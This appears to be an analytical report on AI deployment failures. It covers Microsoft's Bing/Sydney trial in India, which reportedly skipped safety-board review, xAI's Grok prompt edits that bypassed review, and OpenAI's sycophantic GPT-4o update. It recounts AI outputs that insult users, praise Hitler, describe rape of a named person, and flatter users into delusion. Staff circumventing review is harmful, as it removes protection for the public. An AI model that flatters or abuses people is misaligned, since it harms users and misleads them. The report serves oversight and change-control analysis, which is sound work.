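Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that the company had run Sydney in several markets for a year and received "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Semafor, he later conceded that his staff seemed to have overlooked some complaints. His concession is good evidence that the feedback process failed, because he was the executive responsible and it reflects badly on him.

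Meanwhile, a Microsoft spokesperson told reporters that insights from the Indian trials had helped inform the preview. Both statements can be true only if those insights did not include the most important complaint.

Parakhin did not explain how his team missed it. The team may not have analysed data from the forum. The spelling may also have played a part, because a search for "Sydney" would not have matched a title that spelled it "Sidney". A reviewer could quickly test this guess. The support representative's confusion suggests a simpler explanation, which is that nobody had told her about the trial or where to send reports.

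Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave the New York Times a different account in June 2024 (reprinted in the NZ Herald). He said others had told him that the joint safety board learned of a trial in India through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and that the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. If he is right, the board received warnings and could have objected, while the executive in charge of the product believed there were no warnings.

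The two accounts call for different remedies. If the complaint never left the forum, Microsoft needed a way for support staff to pass complaints to engineers, but if reports did reach the board, the company needed a rule for handling them. Windows Central concluded that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it. In a company of that size, some people can be ignorant and others negligent, so a reviewer should record who received each warning and the date they received it.

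### What the joint safety board was supposed to do

The Deployment Safety Board is a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft described it in a statement of its safety policies for the British government's 2023 AI summit. The two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on levels of capability that trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". For each review, staff document how they have identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then separately reviews the finished product, with its filters and other safeguards in place.

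The safety claim was therefore that the board would review any sufficiently capable model before it reached users. A trial on members of the public gives users access to a model, even if the engineers running it consider it a test. If the rules in force in 2022 let staff treat such a trial as something less than a release, the rules had a gap. A reviewer would need the exact wording of the rules to know whether someone broke them or used a gap in them.

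### The evidence that Microsoft bypassed the board

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval for the trial in India, which some OpenAI employees believed had used GPT-4. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor" to the board had approved it.

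Microsoft's denial affected coverage of Kokotajlo's complaint. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the complaint was his only specific one in the article and that Microsoft denied it. It also told readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations that they would be disappointed.

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the GPT-4 test in India and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, quotes the relevant passage. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, was leaving a meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India.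 Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the matter was "completely ignored".

A month later Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, to testify in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. She testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think the model itself was a huge risk. She thought the company should set strong precedents and have processes that it knew people were following reliably, because later models would be more powerful.

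The jury also watched parts of McCauley's recorded testimony. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she spoke of Altman's resistance to oversight and said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. The article reports no comment from her about India. Her testimony fits The New Yorker's description of directors who lacked information, but it should not count as a second sworn statement about the test.

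According to Madhyamam, Microsoft has now acknowledged that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, which contradicts what Shaw said in 2024. The claim that nobody had obtained the board's approval still depends on Campbell's testimony, The New Yorker's sources and Kokotajlo's second-hand account. Several of these people have publicly criticised OpenAI, and Campbell testified for its opponent. But they were right about the model when Microsoft was wrong, which makes the rest of their account more credible, and the bypass very probably happened.

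The date of Microsoft's confirmation is less certain. Madhyamam places it after The New Yorker's article, in April 2026. The New York Times article, as the NZ Herald printed it in June 2024, includes the denial without a correction. The confirmation therefore came between June 2024 and April 2026, and only a dated correction or statement would narrow the range. The date matters for judging Microsoft's candour, because a false denial corrected within days was probably a press office mistake, while one left uncorrected for 22 months misled everyone who relied on it.

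The Deployment Safety Board came up in two other episodes. In April 2024 a Microsoft research group based in Beijing published a model and withdrew it within hours, saying it had "accidentally missed" required safety testing. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* relays a report that Microsoft's policy required the board's approval before publication. In the Musk trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a later model needed the board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. These episodes show that staff could publish a model without the required check on at least one other occasion, and that OpenAI's executives disagreed about when the check applied, though neither is evidence about India.

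### Why the February launch is a separate case

The evidence doesn't support the claim that Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023 without a safety review. Microsoft's 2023 statement lists GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the board's process, and Shaw said that the early 2023 release had approval. Shaw's word alone is not enough, because he was wrong about India, but Kokotajlo's account does not contradict him on this point. Kokotajlo complained that the board did nothing to stop the wider release.

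Shaw credited the approval to a predecessor of the board, but Microsoft's statement dates the board's processes to 2021, well before the launch. Perhaps an older committee used those processes and took its present name later. The minutes of the review would settle this, and would also show what the reviewers knew about long conversations and about India.

OpenAI may also have warned Microsoft before the launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* recounts a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4.

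In India, someone apparently bypassed a check. In February, the check seems to have taken place, but either the tests missed the fault or the people deciding gave too little weight to what they had heard. Making it impossible to deploy a model without the board's approval would have prevented only the event in India.

### The case for a public preview

Microsoft defended the limited preview as a form of testing. In its first-week post, it argued that the only way to improve such a product was to have people use it, and that "this can't be done solely in the lab". This argument has merit because users have millions of different kinds of conversations. A chatbot can also answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, so testers may need many attempts to see a fault.

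Two invented examples show when the argument works. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, whatever the subject or length. A team that holds 1,000 test conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000), while a preview with a million conversations would produce it about 100 times, so the preview is a much better test. Now suppose the fault appears in one long conversation in 200. If all 1,000 of the team's test conversations are long, its chance of missing the fault is less than 1% (0.995^1,000).

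Bing's fault looks more like the second kind. Within about ten days of the launch, reporters from the Associated Press, the New York Times and the Washington Post had hostile or disturbing conversations with Bing Chat. These reports can't be used to measure how often the fault occurred, because journalists whose chats went smoothly had less reason to write about them. Still, three reporters would be unlikely to encounter the fault so quickly if it appeared only once in 10,000 conversations.

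Microsoft also took care over the release. Besides using a waitlist, it made people sign in so that it could act against misuse. ForkLog dates the launch to February 7, so Microsoft publicly described the fault after eight days and limited the length of chats after ten. The Decoder offered a broader defence, arguing that large AI models can benefit society only if companies develop them together with society, and so Microsoft might have been right.

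The November complaint is the main problem with this defence. Scott said such behaviour was impossible to discover in the lab, but Microsoft had already run a trial on real users, and one of them had found the fault and posted the chatbot's replies on the company's own website. If developers can learn about these faults only through public trials, they have more reason to review the results of each trial before starting a bigger one.

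One complaint among an unknown number of users could not show how often the fault occurred, and it would not have justified cancelling the launch. It did justify spending an afternoon testing the new system with Gupta's messages. If the replies had been polite, Microsoft would have had a record to show reporters in February. If they had been abusive, the company could have started the preview with a limit on the length of chats, though not necessarily the five-turn limit it later imposed.

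A public trial counts as a test if the developer has decided beforehand what to look for, who will read the reports and who can delay the next stage because of them. Users should also know that they are taking part, because people who don't know they are testing something are less likely to report its faults to anyone who can fix them. Users in the February preview had signed up for it, but those in India reportedly did not know that they were using GPT-4.

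### How much harm the chatbot did

The documented harm, in India as well as in the preview, was insults, unwanted declarations of love and some distress, which is level 1 on the harm scale. The worst foreseeable harm is more serious, because the chatbot told Gupta that no one would "care about you or help you", and someone in a crisis might have received the same message.

In February 2024, a user who said they had post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, not to use emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Fortune (2024) reported that Copilot kept using them and added, "I don't care if you live or die." The user had posted the exchange on Reddit and did not immediately answer the magazine's questions, so how much harm the exchange did is unknown.

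The February launch scores 2 on the evidence scale. Microsoft's own posts show that the claim about its tests was false, but other safeguards remained, including content filters, the waitlist and the company's ability to change the product within days. The GPT-4 trial in India should have a provisional score of 2 or 3. It probably disproved the claim that the board reviewed every such model first. The exact score depends on what filters the Indian version had, which Microsoft has not made public.

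Sydney may also have done slower harm by influencing later models. Mowshowitz writes that the Indian test had permanent effects because it put the concept of Sydney into training data. This is plausible, since developers train models on text from the web, which was full of Sydney's conversations after February 2023, and later models could have learned to imitate them. But Mowshowitz gives no evidence that any model did. It is also doubtful that the Indian test in particular was to blame, since Gupta's thread attracted little notice until the preview had made Sydney famous. Fortune saw similarities between Copilot's replies and the 2023 conversations, but Microsoft made both chatbots, and they might have shared a flaw for other reasons.

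A developer could settle the matter by training two models on the same data, except with every Sydney transcript removed from one set, and comparing how often each model turned hostile in long conversations. Without such a result, a reviewer should list the effect on later models as a suspicion and leave the harm score at 1.

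## Tracing a change that went live unchecked: Grok, 2025

In India, Microsoft apparently skipped the review of an entire new model. Three incidents in 2025 involved much smaller changes to the instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. No check stopped any of these changes before it went live.

Grok answers questions on X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025. When a user tags @grok in a post, the bot replies with a short public post. To produce the reply, xAI's software collects the standing instructions, which may come from several files and pieces of code, and adds the user's post and the thread around it. The "assembled prompt" is the full set of instructions that the model receives.

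### February: an edit that nobody had to approve

In February users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. Grok revealed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

A chatbot's account of itself is usually weak evidence. It can repeat its instructions because they are part of its input, but that input doesn't show who wrote them or why. In this case Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". In remarks quoted in The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk’s rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale*, Babuschkin said the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help. He added that Musk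 was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

In a post that has since disappeared from X, Babuschkin said that the employee pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). He meant this as a defence of the company, but it shows that one person could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without having to ask anyone first. The employee's previous job is irrelevant, because anyone with the same access could have done the same.

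In the same post, Babuschkin wrote that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company was asking Grok to do. That policy worked as a safeguard here, since users found the instruction by asking for it, but it is a weak one because it depends on somebody asking the right question. xAI has not published the time of the edit, so outsiders can't tell how long the instruction was live.

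### May 14: an edit that bypassed review

Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. One user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got a reply about attacks on white farmers that didn't mention baseball. Users and journalists noticed quickly because the bot did this in so many threads.

xAI explained itself the next day in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. At about 3:15 am on May 14, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The Decoder reported that xAI then restored the previous version of the prompt. xAI gave the time of the edit as "PST", although California was on daylight time in May, so the edit may have happened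 at 4:15 am by local clocks. An investigator matching the edit with login records would need the original timestamp.

xAI did not name the person or explain how they had bypassed the review. "Circumvented" could mean that someone with special access overrode a technical block, in which case xAI needed to restrict that access. It could also mean that staff were expected to ask for a review but the software let them publish without one, in which case xAI needed to build a block. The company also hasn't said whether the review process existed in February. If it did, employees bypassed it twice in three months.

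In the same week, Grok said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered about six million Jews. Sixteen members of Congress wrote in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that xAI had blamed this on the unauthorised modification too. An instruction about South Africa would not obviously cause doubts about the Holocaust. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* describes how the prompts xAI published after the incident told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", and that instruction seems at least as likely a cause. xAI could have checked by asking the model the same question many times with and without the unauthorised edit. If the doubts had continued without the edit, something still in place would have been causing them.

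### July 8: old instructions return through a code update

On July 8 Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic jokes about Jewish surnames. xAI apologised late on July 11 and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

xAI says it normally evaluates a new model, then tests it again when connected to the X bot, with the bot's own system prompt. At about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, however, an update to an "upstream code path", which runs before the model and helps prepare its input, unexpectedly added old instructions to the bot's prompt. xAI no longer intended to use these instructions but had left them in the code.

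Staff saw bad replies the next morning and started to investigate. They looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. In this case, they would have removed a line from the prompt, given the model the same posts as before and seen whether the bad replies stopped. xAI blamed three instructions:

- The bot tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
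- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already says.

The company said these lines led the bot to put being engaging ahead of its other values. The tone instruction also made it continue whatever was already in a thread, so its replies to hateful posts were likely to be hateful too. Bing's model had mirrored its users' tone even without such an instruction.

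xAI disabled the bot on X at 3:13 pm, about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the old instructions, repeated its tests with simulations of the threads that had caused trouble, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It said no other Grok service was affected. According to Jewish Insider, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, called the incident "a bug, plain and simple" and told members of Congress in August that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

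xAI didn't publish the results of its experiments. Outsiders therefore don't know how many threads it tested, how often the bad replies appeared, or whether any of the three lines could cause them alone. Three lines can be present or absent in eight combinations, and a table with the rate of bad replies for each combination would answer the last question. The company also hasn't said who made the update, whether a second person reviewed it, or why the old instructions were still in the code.

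### The line that the public could see

Most people first blamed a different set of instructions. After the May incident, xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its edit history. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reported that the company added several lines there on Sunday, July 6, at 7:01 pm Eastern time. The lines told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated. xAI added them about 31 hours before the upstream update.

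Users noticed a political shift in Grok's replies before the worst posts became widely known. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), published on the morning of July 8, described a reply in which Grok said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new instructions. When Grok started to praise Hitler, the same instructions were an obvious possible cause, and xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt that evening.

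Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, made the same guess on July 10. Two days later he added a note, which appears in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, that xAI had blamed a different set of instructions and that these were missing from its published prompts. In his post on Grok 4 Heavy, he wrote that the line about not being afraid to offend people wasn't anywhere in the history of the published prompts.

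Willison later updated that post twice, both times about whether Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the chatbot, was hiding its prompt or only failing to display it. Neither update affects his finding about the missing line. Because of that omission, anyone who relied on GitHub in July was reading an incomplete record of the bot's instructions, though xAI's internal records may have been complete. Willison thought the company was updating the public copy by hand and recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically.

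The published and unpublished instructions seem to be related. The deprecated set included instructions for Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and the prompt published in May had similar wording. The deprecated set may have been an earlier draft or a variant for another purpose, which would explain why it was still in the code.

### Whether the prompt was the real cause

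Several outside observers doubted that a few lines of text could have had this effect. Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who called it credulous to blame a prompt update, because small prompt edits can't push other models into Nazism and rape fantasies. Bicking added that if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, that suggested xAI was less strict about safety than other developers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. His default explanation was fine-tuning, with the other changes contributing. He also quotes Wyatt Walls, who pointed out that a larger edit two days earlier had removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and web search results. If the bot treated a stranger's post as a reliable source, it could have repeated extremist claims as facts. Another user suspected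 the software that selects the bot's sources, because the bot's answers had changed while the published prompt had not.

These doubts are reasonable, but Mowshowitz was writing before xAI gave its explanation. He was judging the public line, and his argument is weaker when applied to an instruction to match the tone of a hateful thread.

Other evidence supports xAI's account. Mowshowitz notes that, by all reports, the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public bot did not. If both used the same model, the cause was probably something specific to the bot, such as its prompt or its sources. Prompts can also change Grok's answers substantially. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok, using prompts that xAI had published at different times. By the July 11 version, the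 answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. The test measured political opinions, though, so it does not show that a prompt could make Grok praise Hitler.

Musk's comments are harder to reconcile with the company's account. On July 9 he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That Saturday he wrote that hours of work on the system prompt had not fixed "this", because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as News From The States reported. By "this" he may have meant Grok's political leanings in general. If he meant the posts of July 8, he contradicted his company's claim that the underlying model was not at fault.

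Timing offers another check on whether the deprecated instructions were the cause. Mowshowitz describes an exchange, apparently from before the worst posts, in which Grok agreed that Jewish executives used Hollywood to spread subversive themes. He doesn't give a time for it, but X has the timestamps. If Grok wrote it before 11 pm on July 7, the deprecated instructions can't have caused it.

The most likely explanation is that the old instructions triggered the worst posts and that the model was unusually easy to trigger. xAI's statement covers only the trigger. The company could test both parts by taking, say, 200 of the threads from July 8 and running them through the same model under four conditions. These are invented results:

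| Instructions given to the model | Threads with a hateful reply |
|---|---|
| Neither set | 0% |
| Only the public lines of July 6 | 1% |
| Only the deprecated set | 10% |
| Both sets | 30% |

With these results, xAI would be right that the deprecated set was the main cause, but it would have left out that its deliberate edit of July 6 made the problem three times as common. If the rate were already 10% with neither set, the cause would be the model or its sources. Rerunning the threads with the model from June would then show whether later training had made the problem worse. The tests should use X's stored records, because a screenshot may not show everything the bot was responding to. Mowshowitz warns that users can put invisible instructions in their posts.

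### What the posts did to people

The February instruction was meant to mislead people about Grok's owner, but it had no known victims, so its harm score is 0. In May, Grok spread a disputed and inflammatory claim to people who had asked about something else, which scores 1 at most.

The July incident was more serious. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), published by Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, includes a letter to Musk in which members of the House collected examples. At the request of other users, Grok wrote graphic fantasies about raping a named X user and gave advice on breaking into his home. The posts were public, so anyone hostile to him could read them. The users who asked for them share the blame, but a working filter would have blocked their requests. No report describes an attack on the man, but being the subject of such posts is still a serious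 violation of a person's rights.

Grok also aimed antisemitic remarks at an account using the name Cindy Steinberg. Mowshowitz quotes a user who described it as a troll account with stolen and AI-generated photos, so the person Grok insulted may not have existed. Even so, Jewish readers saw Grok treat a common surname as grounds for suspicion. The 16 members of Congress wrote that the bot repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Turkish authorities banned Grok for insulting President Erdoğan and his late mother.

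The House members wrote that countless posts were still online when they sent their letter, and that children had probably seen some of them. The incident also affected the next model, Grok 4. A week later xAI admitted that Grok 4 had searched the web when asked for its surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, as Willison recorded.

A fair harm score for July is 2 because of the posts about the named man, which puts the incident near the upper limit of "low-harm." If xAI is right, "bug" is an accurate term for the mechanism, but it leaves out what the targets experienced.

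### The promises of May and the events of July

On May 15 xAI promised three measures. They are specific enough to compare with what happened eight weeks later.

| Promise in May | What July showed |
|---|---|
| xAI will publish Grok's system prompts, and the public can review every change | The public could read the edit of July 6, but the published history lacked a line that xAI later blamed |
| Extra checks will ensure that employees can't modify the prompt without review | A code update added instructions to the prompt as a side effect; xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the update |
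| A team will monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day | The update went live at about 11 pm, staff noticed bad replies in the morning, and the bot stayed on until 3:13 pm |

xAI partly kept the promise to publish. It deserves some credit for this, because most of its competitors published nothing, and outsiders could find the gap only because there was a public record to check. It was still publishing the prompt for the X bot in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

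The company may have kept its promise about review as worded. The promise covered employees who modify the prompt, which fitted the incident in May. By July, perhaps no employee could edit the prompt file alone, and perhaps two people approved the code update without realising what it would do to the prompt. Even so, Grok ran on instructions that nobody had checked, which the promise was meant to prevent.

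Nothing published shows whether the monitoring team existed. If it did, it either missed the posts overnight or couldn't switch off the bot. The members of Congress asked Musk which checks xAI had introduced after May and whether it had followed a different process in July. Lim's August letter answered a separate group of lawmakers, and Jewish Insider's account of it mentions new testing protocols but not what happened to the May measures.

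The February incident scores 2 on the evidence scale because the edit needed nobody's approval, but users could see the prompt and caught the change. The May and July incidents both score 3. In May, the edit bypassed review and no other safeguard kept the replies from the public. In July, xAI announced after the worst posts that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, which suggests that any earlier filter was ineffective.

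### What change control for a prompt needs

The changes reached Grok through an edit that needed no approval, an edit that bypassed the approval process, and a code update that brought back old text. Rules covering only a single prompt file would not have caught the code update, so change control has to cover the full prompt once it is assembled.

Tracing a change starts with a single record of what is live. Whenever the software assembles the bot's standing instructions, it can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. It can then compare the fingerprint with those of approved versions and alert staff if none match. On July 7, that alert could have gone out with the bot's first reply after the update. If the developer also publishes the instructions from this record, the public copy can't fall behind the live version.

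A second person should review every change that could alter the prompt, including changes to the prompt files, the code that assembles them, the settings that turn instructions on and off, and the rules for choosing sources. The software should block any change that person hasn't approved, at any hour. The reviewer also needs to see the assembled prompt before and after the change, because someone who sees only a few altered lines of code may not realize that they restore a page of old instructions. Deleting unused instructions removes that risk.

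Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, recommended them to xAI in the Financial Times article that The Irish Times reprinted. For a chatbot, staff run a fixed set of posts through the old and new assembled prompts and compare the replies. Judging by the three incidents, the set should include questions about the company's owner, ordinary questions about subjects like baseball, and threads full of hate. The tests have to run after code updates as well as prompt edits, and they should be part of the release software so that someone who skips the review can't also skip them.

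A small first release limits the damage from anything the tests miss. If the July update had applied to only 1% of Grok's replies, the trope that it repeated more than 100 times in an hour might have appeared about once. But users are less likely to notice one bad post than 100, so staff or an automated classifier must check the replies from the trial group. Otherwise, the developer may take a lack of complaints as evidence that the update works and release it to everyone.

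Finally, staff need a fast way to return to the last approved version, even before they know what went wrong. xAI noticed the bad replies in the morning and disabled the bot at 3:13 pm, at least three hours later. Staff could have undone the previous night's update without identifying the three harmful lines, but they needed a list of everything that had changed in the past day. xAI's remark that it "later determined" the cause suggests that they didn't immediately connect the replies to the update. Removing the public "politically incorrect" line that evening may have been a first attempt at a fix that targeted the wrong text.

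| Control | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record of what is live | Would have alerted staff to the edit | Would have alerted staff to the edit | Would have alerted staff to the added text |
| Review of every path | Would have stopped it, if the reviewer objected | Would have stopped it, if the software enforced the review | Would probably have stopped it, if the reviewer saw the assembled prompt |
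| Regression tests | Would have caught it only with a question about Musk or Trump | Would have caught it with almost any question | Would probably have caught it with hateful threads |
| Small first release | Fewer people misled | Far fewer off-topic replies | Far fewer hateful posts |
| Fast reversal | No prevention; xAI says it reversed the edit promptly | No prevention | No prevention, but could have saved hours |

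All of these controls depend on the company wanting to stop a bad change. The July 6 edit seems to have been deliberate, and it fitted Musk's public complaints that Grok was "parroting legacy media". By July 15 xAI had restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder. A former xAI employee told the Financial Times that staff were trying to force Grok toward a particular view "without sufficient safety testing" and were probably under pressure from Musk. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that another former employee sued the company in June 2026, claiming it had fired him for raising such concerns. Neither account proves that anyone overruled a reviewer of Grok's prompt.

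An investigator can look for direct evidence of whether reviewers check prompt changes by asking for the ones they rejected or sent back. xAI edits Grok's prompts often, sometimes several times a month. If reviewers rejected none of those edits in a year, they were probably approving whatever they received.

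## Reviewing a launch decision that overruled testers: GPT-4o, April 2025

xAI's changes to Grok went live without passing the checks that should have caught them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through all of the company's usual checks. Some testers had doubts about it, and OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it.

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the incident. After the update, the chatbot flattered people and agreed with them to an absurd degree. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports. One user told the chatbot that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. It replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that after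 an hour of conversation, the chatbot insisted they were a messenger from God.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, and users began complaining right away. By Sunday staff could see the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On May 2 OpenAI published a longer account of how it had decided to launch the update.

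### What each check showed

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

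The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a vibe check. A member of the team said HH felt off. Its replies pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

| Check | Result for the update | Could it block the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including on behaviour, but none measured flattery | Not formally, as far as is known, but low-scoring versions never reached the A/B test |
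| Safety evaluations | HH was among the best-scoring versions | Yes, mostly over harm that a malicious user might do |
| A/B test | Users liked HH and came back to it | No known rule, but this result decided the launch |
| Vibe checks | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | No, the people deciding could overrule the testers |

OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance and mirroring (copying a user's tone or views), but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

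The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed flattery on Slack but wrote something vaguer in its test report. The dated messages would settle this, which matters because overruling a specific warning that the model flatters people is harder to excuse than overruling a vague one that the model feels off.

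Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account says who gave final approval. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who was accountable for the release and what score the update had needed to pass.

### How good changes combined badly

The update changed how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Giving weight to a new signal reduces the influence of the others, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

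An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to put their savings into a café that serves soggy cereal. The primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the user-rating signal gives them 4 and 9. User ratings start with 20% of the weight, and two training changes each add five percentage points.

| Changes made | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
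|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Either one alone | 25% | 7.0 | 6.75 |
| Both | 30% | 6.8 | 6.9 |

An engineer who tested either change alone would see the honest answer score higher. With both changes, training would favour flattery. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch but had no test that would have revealed this reversal.

Willison was surprised that OpenAI had not trained on the thumbs data in this way before. But according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, the company already relied heavily on another kind of user preference. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. The April update therefore probably strengthened a tendency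 that earlier versions already had.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote on X that the system message the update launched with had "unintended behavior effects". A reviewer should ask whether users in the A/B test had the same system message, because if they didn't, OpenAI released a different product from the one it tested.

### The claims that failed

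OpenAI did not check for sycophancy before each release, even though its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, said they should not be sycophantic. Staff had discussed the risk for some time and had begun work on tests. They could have closed this gap sooner, since Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

The launch also depended on the claim that the decision-makers would weigh conflicting evidence soundly. OpenAI could have avoided its mistake with what it knew in April. Testers thought the model was too eager to please, and the company answered with figures showing that people liked it, which could also be true of a model that was too eager to please. This is better evidence than OpenAI's later statement that its decision was wrong, which a reviewer should not rely on because the company already knew how badly the release had gone.

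### Why the A/B test could not settle the matter

A reviewer should ask what each test result would have been if the defect were present. A flattering model would do as well as an honest one on mathematics questions, and about as well on tests of whether it helps malicious users. It might do better in an A/B test. The vibe check did go worse, and it was the only one of OpenAI's checks that was likely to go worse because of flattery.

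Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% probability that an update is overly flattering. Suppose also that overly flattering updates win their A/B tests 80% of the time, and other updates win half the time. If the update wins, the probability that it is overly flattering rises from 20% to 29% (0.16 divided by 0.56).

Now suppose that testers feel uneasy about 60% of flattering updates and 15% of others. Their unease alone would raise the probability that this update is flattering from 20% to 50%. Adding the A/B win raises it to 62%, if the two results are otherwise independent. With these figures, the win is a reason to take the testers' doubts more seriously, though OpenAI treated it as a reason to discount them.

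Experiments support the assumption that people can like flattery that does them no good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering version of GPT-4o. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. People described the two versions as objective or fair about equally often, so many of them apparently didn't notice the flattery.

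However, the researchers had told the other version to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so it was not a neutral adviser. Some participants may simply have disliked the criticism.

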